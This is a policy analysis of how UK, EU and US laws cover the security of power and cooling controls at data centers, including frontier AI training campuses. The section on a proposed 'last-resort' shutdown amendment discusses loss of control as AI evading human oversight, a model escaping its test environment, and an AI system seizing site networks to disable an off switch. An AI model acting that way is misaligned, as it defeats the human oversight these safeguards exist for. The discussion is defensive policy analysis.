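In the EU, the reporting test for cloud services depends on the effect on users, and a cloud company's own training halls have none. If only those halls go down, the company might still have to report under the general test, which is a direct financial loss above €500,000. If each chip and its share of the server draws 2 kW and would rent for €2 an hour, the campus has 250,000 chips and an idle hour wastes €500,000 of computing. But the regulation's recitals count replacement hardware and lost revenue as losses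 and exclude ordinary running costs. A three-hour breakdown that damaged nothing might therefore not be reportable. An attack probably would be, because malicious access that could cause severe disruption is reportable on its own.

The United States has a broader test, although it isn't in force yet. CIRCIA's definition of a substantial incident includes a cyberattack that disrupts a company's business or industrial operations. Training a model is a business operation for an AI developer, so the developer would have to report an attack that disrupted training even if its customers noticed nothing.

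### Do size thresholds and near-miss reports answer the objection?

Supporters of the UK's approach can reply that it works without identifying what a data center is used for. One MP objected in committee that capacity "is not the same as criticality", since a large backup site may matter less than a small one on which many services depend. According to Hansard, Narayan answered that capacity was a proxy, and that the critical supplier rules would partly cover smaller but highly critical sites that supply essential services. The proxy works well for AI campuses. It may bring in some huge sites that no essential service depends on, but that is an advantage if the aim is to protect frontier AI campuses.

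The UK bill's threshold also still applies when a site's use changes. A developer may train a model in a hall one month and use the same chips to answer customers' questions the next. That change could affect whether the developer has any duties under NIS2, but the campus would remain regulated under the UK's bill throughout.

Near-miss reporting also helps. An operator that found an intruder in the chiller controls would have to tell Ofcom if the incident could have had a significant impact, even if the training run never slowed. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting "could have had", which would have weakened this rule, but perhaps less than it appears, because the bill separately covers incidents with a significant impact on the security of the systems behind the service. An intruder who can change every set point on a campus has arguably already had that impact.

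These are good answers to the claim that the laws miss AI campuses altogether, but they don't settle how much protection a campus needs. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and the aim of limiting incidents is to keep the service running. A developer with an in-house campus could say that a halted training run harms only the developer, that it has already weighed the cost, and that modest security is therefore proportionate. That position is reasonable for an ordinary cooling failure, because the developer bears the loss and so has good reason to buy a spare chiller.

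That argument is less convincing if the attacker is a foreign state trying to delay a rival's AI development, because the harm then extends beyond the developer. A minister could respond with a national security direction under Part 4 of the UK's bill, which could cover an in-house campus because the bill regulates large enterprise sites.

Ministers could also make regulations under the bill. According to a DSIT memorandum, these could cover the security of the physical environment that houses information systems, and supplies without which an essential activity would be at risk of disruption. That might include the on-site gas plant. Ministers could add AI training as an essential activity in its own right only if they considered it essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. They would struggle to show that today, but they don't need to, because running a large data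 center is already listed as an essential activity.

### Blyth, Abilene and Richland Parish

Real campuses are messier than the three arrangements, mainly because of how companies finance them.

The campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland is the closest British example of a leased campus. Its developer is QTS, a data center landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone. In September 2025 the government included the site in the North East AI Growth Zone. Growth zones are areas that can support more than 500 MW of data centers. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues put the cost at £10 billion, for up to 10 data centers and an expected 400 permanent jobs on site. QTS would clearly have duties under the bill, whoever its tenants are and whether or not they train AI models. With about 40 staff for each building, spread over several shifts, the site will probably rely heavily on remote monitoring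 and outside contractors, and the bill covers those contractors least well.

The campus in Abilene, Texas, has a longer chain of companies. The developer Crusoe announced in March 2025 that the site would have eight buildings and 1,200 MW of capacity. Crusoe and outside investors own the buildings, and Oracle rents them and supplies computing to OpenAI. Crusoe's plans also included an on-site gas plant of about 360 MW. If the campus were in the EU, authorities would expect the buildings' owners and Oracle to secure it. In the United States, NERC's standards would require a registered owner and a registered operator, but nobody has a general duty to protect the cooling. The gas plant may also fall outside the grid's security standards if it sends little power to the grid, although it could power almost a third of the site.

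Meta owns only a small part of its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, although it looks like an in-house campus. Under the financing Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital were to own 80% of the venture that holds the buildings, and Meta 20%. Meta would lease the site back and manage it. The plan was for more than 2,000 MW.

If Hyperion were in Europe, its legal classification would depend on the wording of each law. The UK's bill would cover the site whether or not it counted as an enterprise data center, because it is so large. The bill defines an enterprise data center as one that a company owns or manages, which would include Hyperion. The UK government's factsheet mentions only the owner, and Meta doesn't own the site. NIS2's exclusion, read literally, requires the same company to own and operate the data center, so Hyperion might lose the exclusion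 because of its financing deal. Meta would have a security duty either way, because NIS2 also lists social networks, but an AI developer with an identical campus and no social network might have none.

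## Do laws aimed at AI developers protect the buildings?

Laws aimed at AI developers mostly protect the model, not the building. The EU's AI Act requires security for a powerful model's physical infrastructure, but the code of practice that explains this duty is mainly about stopping people from stealing the model. The AI powers that the UK is adding to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concern what AI might do to essential services. American laws on frontier AI don't mention power or cooling.

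### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Frontier models are well above that threshold.

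The Act doesn't define that infrastructure. It could mean only the servers that store and run the model, or it could include the power and cooling they need. Recital 115, which explains the duty, gives some support to both readings. Its list of things to secure includes servers and data sets but no building equipment. Its list of threats includes cyberattacks in general, which include attacks through a BMS.

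The narrower reading fits the article's purpose better. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm from a model's capabilities or its wide use. A thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards, while overheating a training hall only delays the model's training. The wider reading is more persuasive for a site that runs a finished model on which hospitals or banks depend.

The duty applies wherever the model's computers are, so a developer that sells a model in the EU must protect the model's infrastructure even in Abilene, Texas, where no American law sets a general duty to protect the cooling. But the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover one that a developer keeps for purely internal use. On a leased campus, the developer has the duty and would have to get any protection for the chillers through its contract with the landlord.

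### What the code of practice covers

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security repeats the phrase about physical infrastructure, then links the duty to unauthorised release of a model, unauthorised access to it, and theft, but not to sabotage of power or cooling.

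The detailed measures mostly concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers must track where they store unreleased weights, encrypt them, limit who can access them and guard against dishonest staff. One measure covers the building, requiring developers to restrict physical access to data centers and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices. That would help keep a stranger away from a chiller's controller, but it wouldn't stop the hypothetical intruder, who logged in remotely with a cooling contractor's account.

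Developers worried about theft have one good reason to examine the building management system (BMS), because an intruder could use it to get closer to the model weights if it shares a network with the servers. The obvious remedy is to separate the two networks, which protects the servers but leaves the BMS exposed to its own contractors.

The code also exempts a model from the security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one, and the measures end once a developer publishes a model's weights. These exemptions are fairly strong evidence that the drafters had theft in mind, because nobody needs to steal a model when it or a better one is free. They make no sense for sabotage, since a campus that trains open models can overheat as easily as any other.

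Most large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta still has the Article 55 duty and must show its compliance another way. It could in principle choose a method that covers cooling at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but nothing in the Act clearly requires one.

### What the Commission can enforce

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the article only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to comply, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

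The Commission can examine a model through its interfaces or source code, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models give it no express right to enter a data center. It could ask a developer in writing who can change the cooling settings at its training site, but would have to rely largely on the answer. Under NIS2, national authorities can inspect a site, but only if NIS2 covers the company that runs it.

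The incident rules similarly focus on the model. Under the code, a developer has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its weights. An attack on the chillers doesn't fit this rule well, because the breach would only affect the model indirectly and might do no more than delay its training.

### The UK's October 2026 clause on AI

The UK government began considering powers over AI for its cyber bill in late summer. On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on October 12, Narayan (2026) mentioned near-miss reporting and better protection against "loss of control". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national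 defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, and gives hospitals and utilities as examples of services to protect.

The government tabled its clause a week later, on October 19. According to Telecompaper, the clause is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. A critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. Both accounts could be right, since governments often take wide powers even when their aims are modest.

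Smith objects that the clause arrived so late that Parliament had only about one day to examine it, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose developers might hold them back. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. This is evidence that developers already treat the markets differently, but not of what a new clause would do. Her objection about scrutiny is stronger, because much of the detail will come in regulations that Parliament can't amend.

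### When an AI developer could be a critical supplier

Smith argues that if an energy company or data center uses an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill. The government's examples are more traditional. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* mentions companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies.

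The bill's original test covers only direct suppliers, and only if an incident in their own computer systems could cause serious disruption. Some AI companies could meet it. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling cooling at some of its own data centers. If a company sold a similar service to British colocation operators and ran it from the cloud, someone who broke into the service could overheat many halls at once, so Ofcom would have good grounds to designate that company.

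A developer whose chatbot helps the same operators write emails is a much weaker candidate. So is the developer of an open-weight model that an operator downloads and runs itself. That developer may have no contract with the operator, and an attack on the developer's systems wouldn't affect the operator's copy. Smith's warning includes open-weight models, which seems to go further than the original test allows, although the October clause may have widened the test. The peers' amendment on intermediaries, in UK Parliament's list, would also have widened it.

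The critical supplier rules do little to protect AI campuses. A developer that rents a campus is the landlord's customer, not its supplier, so the rules don't apply to that relationship. They could improve the security of cooling that an AI system controls, but not of the cooling that AI systems need to run.

Baroness Kidron proposed a stricter approach in August. Her amendment, listed by the UK Parliament, would have required the government's AI Security Institute to approve certain AI services before their release in the UK. Developers would have had to show, for example, that their services couldn't carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure on their own. The amendment might have protected a BMS from hacking by AI, but it wouldn't have required anyone to change its default password.

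### Is the AI clause Lords Amendment 33?

The clause's final form was still unsettled on December 5, because the two Houses hadn't yet agreed on the bill's text.

On November 24, MPs rejected a proposed change to Lords Amendment 33 by 278 to 93. The evidence is too weak to treat this as a vote on the AI clause. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) identifies the amendment only by its number and shows that 86 Conservatives voted for the change and 275 Labour MPs voted against it. That split is consistent with a Conservative attempt to alter the government's AI powers, but equally consistent with a dispute about almost any other part of the bill.

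The vote probably wasn't about the shutdown power that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed, because no Liberal Democrat voted on either side. If Amendment 33 is the AI clause, the clause survived this challenge.

### The "last-resort" shutdown amendment

The peers Clement-Jones and Kidron wanted ministers to be able to order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel first proposed this in the Commons, with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons passed the bill in June without his amendment, and the two peers tabled a revised version of it in August.

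Their amendment would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" over data centers and widely used AI systems. To use them, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there was a security or operational compromise of an important computer system
- an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life

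The minister would then have had to give Parliament a report within seven days.

Sobel's version applied only if the AI system was available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The peers' revised version also covers an AI system "operating from data centres", which includes the important case of an unreleased model that gets out of a developer's own test environment.

Operators of data centers that train or run AI would have needed the technical equipment to carry out a shutdown, a secure communication channel for the minister, and regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failure to meet these requirements would have been a crime, with up to two years in prison. The offence would not have covered refusal to obey the shutdown order, which ministers would have had to deal with elsewhere in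 the regulations.

#### Arguments for and against it

Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Speed is the best argument for the amendment. The Cabinet Office expects that an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle. A national security direction under Part 4 of the bill might already include an order to switch something off, but such an order is of little use if nobody at the site has practised carrying it out.

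The objection in Kelly's headline, that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology, has some force here. Many of the AI systems that British hospitals and banks use run partly or wholly in other countries, and switching off a site in Slough won't stop a model in Virginia. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of the AI system as well as the building, but a foreign company might not obey.

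A shutdown could also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. On a campus that only trains AI, the main harm is lost work. But at the hypothetical 60 MW colocation site, one tenant's AI system might share a building with a hospital's records and a payments company. The amendment doesn't require ministers to spare the other tenants, though a sensible minister would shut down only one hall or one tenant's servers where possible.

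#### The security of a built-in off switch

The most direct problem for power and cooling controls is that an intruder could use the shutdown equipment too.

Opening the main breaker wouldn't stop the servers, because the batteries and generators would take over. A remote shutdown system would have to override the backup power, cut the supply somewhere after the batteries, or shut down the servers directly. An attacker who gained control of that system could use it to bypass the site's redundancy. If several large campuses used the same system, a single flaw could also remove thousands of megawatts of demand from the grid at once.

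Texas already requires equipment for remotely disconnecting large new sites from the grid, but a disconnected site still has its generators. To work, the British proposal would have needed to do more than cut off grid power.

The amendment required the minister's communication channel to be secure but didn't set any protections for the switch itself. The operator's general security duty would probably have covered the switch if it was a programmable device, since a false command would interrupt the service. Ministers could also have set specific protections in the regulations.

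The best design is probably the simplest. The amendment doesn't require a signal from London to open the breakers, so an operator could use a secure phone line, a way to verify the caller, and trained staff with a manual switch that isn't connected to any network. This would take minutes instead of seconds, but an attacker would have to be in the building or deceive the staff. Staff could also leave the cooling on until the chips had cooled and keep other tenants' halls running. In an AI emergency, an AI system that had taken over the site's networks couldn't disable the switch. Operators would need enough staff on site at night, and a campus that relies on remote monitoring might not have them.

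#### What happened to the amendment

Peers had reached this part of the bill by early September. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at clause 37, and the shutdown power would have come after clause 29. Peers don't vote in Grand Committee, and one objection can block an amendment, so the shutdown power's sponsors very probably withdrew it or didn't move it. They could have tried again at a later stage, but there is no clear sign that it entered the bill. Telecompaper and Smith describe the government's October clause as being about investigating and testing AI, not switching off buildings.

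### American laws, the White House accord and the bills in Congress

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, but it doesn't have to mention power or cooling. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model, but an overheated training hall wouldn't normally count.

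SB 53 could still protect cooling if a developer chose to cover it in its published framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking that framework, so a promise to secure the building management system would become enforceable. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason not to make the promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets no requirements for a building's electrical or cooling controls. Neither did the version the legislature passed in June 2025. That version called for "physical" as well as technical protections, but their purpose was to prevent unauthorised access to models or their misuse. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

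The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their "internal controls" are due by January 31, 2027. The phrase presumably means management procedures, not chiller controllers. An auditor could reasonably ask about the security of training sites, and the standards could cover it, but nothing in Reuters' account suggests that they will.

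The three main proposals on frontier AI in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to a December 2026 analysis by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer describes no requirements for facility controls in any of them.

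The SAFE AI Act could affect power and cooling controls indirectly. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, so a data center operator might be able to claim compensation if an AI agent broke into its building management system. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might notice poor security at a campus the developer runs itself. On a leased campus, however, the landlord usually owns the chillers and holds their passwords, and the evaluators would have no obvious reason to visit the landlord's offices.

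## Is there evidence that such duties make control systems safer?

There is some evidence that security duties make companies work harder on security, but little that they make control systems safer. Companies under the UK's existing rules report better policies, more spending and more attention from their boards, but the UK government has acknowledged that it can't tell whether the rules have reduced the number of incidents. Very little of the research looks at power and cooling in data centers.

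### Surveys of regulated companies in the UK

The NIS Regulations 2018 are a useful test because they already cover energy and water companies, which depend heavily on operational technology (OT). The UK government first reviewed the regulations in May 2020 and decided it was too early to judge their long-term impact, according to its *NIS Directive and NIS Regulations 2018*.

The UK Government followed with a fuller review in 2022, the *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*. Officials invited all 605 regulated organisations to complete an online survey, and 82 did. Of these, 68 were operators of essential services, about 16% of all such operators, and 14 were digital service providers.

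Of the 68 operators, 71% reported that their boards gave cyber security more support. In response to the regulations, 28% had introduced new security policies and 51% had strengthened existing ones. Regulators reported that companies were updating their old systems, which is a good sign for the security of operational technology.

These results probably make the regulations look more effective than they were. Companies that had done a lot of work had more reason to answer a voluntary survey, and 85% of the operators had started improving their security before the regulations existed. Regulators thought the rules had mostly sped up work that companies would have done anyway. The government also unfairly compared the operators with businesses in general, only 33% of which had a formal cyber security policy. Of the 68 operators, 65 were large, and large companies tend to have more policies of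 every kind.

The headline results don't separate OT from office computers either, so a water company that rewrote its email policy but left its pump controllers unchanged could still have counted as improved.

The survey is more informative about suppliers. Only 9% of operators had the resources to manage risks from both their direct suppliers and companies further down the supply chain, while 51% could manage risks only from direct suppliers. A data center with the resources of the second group might check its cooling contractor but not the manufacturer whose technicians do the work.

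### Why there were so few incident reports

Before the regulations began, the government assumed that companies would report 1,348 incidents a year. They reported about 13 a year, according to *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2022), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind the government's regulations. The total was 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. Ofcom received one report that met the threshold from 2021 to 2023, according to its *Networks and information systems regulation incidents*.

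These numbers don't show that the rules prevented more than a thousand incidents a year, because there is no count from before 2018 to compare them with. The reporting threshold was also high. David Cook, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, told MPs that a company wouldn't have had to report an intruder who was in its network waiting to attack, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting)* (2026). The government acknowledged that the NCSC heard informally about far more incidents than regulators did, and that some of those reported to regulators may not have been cyber incidents.

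Industry surveys suggest that OT incidents are fairly common. In a 2025 survey of more than 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company, 21.5% of organisations reported an incident in the past year, according to Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year*. At that rate, more than 90 of the UK's 436 operators of essential services would have an incident each year. This estimate is rough, because a security vendor sponsored the survey and many of the incidents may have been minor.

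The new bill would make the figures even harder to interpret. It would require companies to report many more kinds of incident, so the total should rise even if control systems become safer. DSIT also points out that companies with better security detect more intrusions. It plans to track other measures, including results under the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), companies' improvement plans and enforcement action. The next full review is due in 2027, although DSIT is considering whether that is too soon.

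For data centers, Ofcom could measure the controls directly, without waiting for an attack. It could count the sites where a contractor can change cooling settings with only a password, and measure how long staff take to notice a harmless test change to a set point.

### European spending

The EU's evidence is mainly about spending. ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,080 professionals in critical sectors, 83% of them from large enterprises. The median security budget was €1.5 million, and companies were moving money from staff to technology and outside services, according to HaystackID's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*. In the previous edition, ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* (2024), information security made up 9% of IT investment, 1.9 percentage points more than in 2022.

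It is too early to credit NIS2 with much of this. ENISA described the 2024 edition as a snapshot from before the directive took effect in the newly covered sectors. For the 2025 edition, ENISA asked about 2024 IT budgets, and member states had until October 2024 to pass laws implementing the directive.

IT budgets are also a poor measure of how secure cooling controls are, because facilities departments often run those controls. A company could replace every insecure chiller controller without changing its IT spending. It could also double its IT security budget and still have factory passwords on its chillers.

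### Audits of the North American grid

NERC's CIP standards have bound large North American power companies for more than 15 years, so they should offer the best evidence about mandatory rules for operational technology. But much of the public evidence is about compliance, not whether the rules made control systems safer.

FERC's staff audit some companies each year and publish general lessons without naming the companies. They have usually found that most of the companies' procedures meet the standards. But in January 2019, NERC proposed a $10 million penalty against one group of companies for 127 violations, 13 of which it rated as serious risks.

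These cases show that auditors can find weaknesses in OT and make companies fix them, which is more than the UK's surveys show. But audits can't measure how many attacks would have succeeded without the standards. Researchers could compare the companies with local distribution networks, which the standards mostly leave out, but attackers may not be equally interested in both.

Full compliance can also leave a large risk in place. In August 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the standards didn't fully address NIST's cybersecurity framework. It also found that the size threshold for the full set of requirements was chosen without considering the risk of a coordinated attack on many smaller sites. Data centers that share a vendor's remote-support platform face a similar risk.

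### What the UK expects data centers to pay

In its November 2025 impact assessment, DSIT estimated that regulating data centers would cost £149 million over ten years, with a range of £118 million to £214 million. It assumed that the rules would initially cover 64 operators. The table shows its main estimates per operator, which exclude the cost of incident reporting.

| Cost per operator | DSIT's estimate |
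|---|---|
| Reading the new rules | £1,133, once |
| Physical security | £114,454, once |
| Changing contracts | £1,348 before overheads, once |
| Extra cyber security staff and outside help | £181,464 to £211,363 a year |
| Proving compliance | £519 a year |

DSIT took most of these figures from reviews of companies already under the NIS Regulations, such as energy and water suppliers. Some look too low for data centers. The physical security estimate is less than the £195,000 that Guy's and St Thomas' needed for new air conditioning at one hospital, and a data center operator may have a dozen sites. The compliance estimate is based partly on 24 hours of lawyers' and managers' time a year. The energy regulator Ofgem has 335 pages of guidance on OT, and reading guidance of that length could take much of the 24 hours.

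DSIT couldn't estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent, so it calculated a break-even point instead of putting a monetary value on the benefits. If an attack costs a large company in the information sector about £1.1 million, the bill would have to prevent 109 attacks a year on data centers and managed service providers combined, or about one for every eight companies.

By the same method, the duties would have to prevent about 16 attacks a year on data centers alone to break even, or one for every four operators. That number seems high because the £1.1 million covers only the company under attack, while most of the harm from a data center outage falls on tenants and their customers. If the total cost of a typical attack, including theirs, were £10 million, preventing about two a year would be enough.

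DSIT gives only one example of what regulating data centers could achieve, and it is again the London hospital failure. That example supports minimum cooling standards better than it supports a cyber security law.

DSIT also reported that the industry claims it already meets any relevant standards. If so, the duties should cost less than £149 million, but they will also prevent fewer attacks.

#### The Regulatory Policy Committee's view

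The committee initially rejected DSIT's assessment because DSIT hadn't properly explained why it ruled out other options. The committee accepted a revised version in July 2025 (RPC, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2025). Its "fit for purpose" rating means only that DSIT had justified its choice well enough, so it isn't evidence that the law will work.

The committee still questioned how DSIT had arrived at 64 data center operators, and whether the 20% adjustments it used to test its estimates were arbitrary. The first question is a good one. DSIT used 64 in its low, central and high scenarios because it was certain of the number, but elsewhere it listed the number of enterprise data centers in scope as a gap in its evidence.

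The committee's most important criticism was that DSIT hadn't explained how a future review would separate the law's effects from everything else that affects cyber security. The 2022 review had the same problem. DSIT published another impact assessment in May 2026, which may have updated the figures.

### Ofcom's staff and skills

Regulators told MPs on February 3, 2026, how they were preparing (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2026). Natalie Black, who leads Ofcom's work on infrastructure, called data centers "quite a substantial increase in responsibilities" and had been visiting sites. She expected to add tens of staff but couldn't give an exact number until ministers wrote the detailed rules.

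Tens of staff should be enough for 64 operators if they have the right skills. Black said that about 60% of Ofcom's existing cyber team came from the private sector, and that she hoped to recruit from universities accredited by the NCSC. Those routes should produce good cyber security specialists, but Ofcom also needs people who know what happens to a data hall when a chilled-water valve closes. Ofgem has 43 people working on cyber regulation and can call on a separate engineering team. Ofcom will probably need engineers of its own, or an agreement to borrow Ofgem's.

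Recruitment will be difficult for the regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office plans to double its team of about 15, but Ian Hulme, who works there, warned MPs that the regulators were "all fishing in the same pond" for skilled people. The companies they regulate will also compete for those people.

### Industry complaints about reporting

Companies' main complaint to MPs was about incident reports. Jill Broom of the trade body techUK said her members didn't understand what "capable of having" a significant impact meant, and that the rule might cover almost everything. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, an association of security professionals, expected companies to report too much, which would waste their time and the regulators'. techUK (2026) also asked for early consultation on the detailed rules and a single website for all reports. Black told MPs that Ofcom was looking for a way to offer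 single reporting.

A single website for reporting would be an easy improvement, because organisations that must report a cooling failure may still be trying to restart their servers.

The colocation company VIRTUS Data Centres, which runs 11 data centers in the UK, had a narrower objection. Its *Written Evidence to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Committee* (2026) argued that the company can't see its customers' networks and so can't report attacks on them. Even when a customer tells VIRTUS about an attack, a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from telling the government. The company asked for the bill to exclude incidents that affect only customers' systems.

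This request is reasonable and wouldn't weaken the rules on power and cooling. VIRTUS itself lists power supply, cooling and environmental controls among the operator's responsibilities. An operator can see who logged in to its own building management system even without access to its tenants' servers.

VIRTUS also wanted regulators to accept its existing certificates as evidence of good practice. It holds several, including ISO/IEC 27001 and the business continuity standard ISO 22301. As with Lord Clement-Jones's proposal, Ofcom would have to check whether the certificates cover the chillers.

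### Outcomes or fixed rules

The UK's bill and, to a lesser extent, NIS2 set the outcomes operators must achieve and let them decide how. The alternative is to require specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication on every remote account.

The best argument for requiring outcomes rather than setting fixed rules is that OT varies so much. Stuart Okin, who runs cyber regulation at Ofgem, told MPs that energy companies often use embedded systems that don't have a screen. Ofgem therefore starts with the CAF and uses its own guidance to explain how each outcome applies to that equipment. A fixed rule that suits a new controller might be impossible to follow on a 15-year-old one, or might force an operator to shut down its cooling to install an update.

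The best argument for fixed rules is that they give companies a clear target and more bargaining power. Cook told MPs that large organisations need several years to change, so they need to know where they are heading. He also argued that a small company often can't persuade a big IT supplier to accept security terms unless the law requires them. A small colocation operator would have the same difficulty persuading a global controls company to give up permanent access to the operator's chillers, but wouldn't have to negotiate if the law banned such access.

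Supporters of outcome-based rules can reply that detailed guidance also gives companies a target, and that a regulator can update it without new legislation. This answers Cook's first point but not his second, because a vendor has no duty to follow guidance written for its customers. Jen Ellis, an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warned that letting each regulator "choose their own adventure" could confuse companies that answer to more than one.

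The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The grid standards are more prescriptive than the NIS Regulations, but the results of the two can't be compared. When the UK government asked operators how to improve the CAF, 23% of the 39 who answered wanted it to be less specific and more holistic, while others wanted more specific requirements.

A short list of fixed rules within an outcome-based law would probably work best. Operators should have to change factory passwords, record every change to a cooling setting and end contractors' access when a job is finished. These measures hardly depend on the age of the equipment if a modern gateway sits in front of the old controllers. Decisions about spare chillers or when to replace old controllers vary more from site to site, so they are better governed by required outcomes and inspectors' judgment.

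### Penalties over power and cooling

No regulator seems to have publicly penalised a data center operator over the security of its power or cooling controls. Few regulators have had the chance, because the UK's bill and Singapore's new law aren't in force, the United States has no general duty to enforce, and many of the national laws under NIS2 are recent. Regulators may also have issued penalties without publishing them, since they don't always name the companies they punish.

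Penalties have also been rare under the UK's existing rules. In the 2022 review, 49% of operators said the threat of enforcement hadn't led them to improve their services' resilience. The government wanted to find out why regulators weren't using their powers when they had good reason to. Okin told MPs Ofgem had used all its enforcement powers over seven years, including penalties, but those cases involved energy companies.

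The closest case is a cooling failure at a Singapore data center in October 2023. A contractor working on an upgrade mistakenly sent a signal that closed valves in the chilled-water system. Singapore's financial regulator responded by barring DBS, one of the affected banks, from making non-essential IT changes for six months, partly because of the bank's earlier outages. DBS was a tenant, and the regulator had authority over the bank but not over the company that ran the chillers.
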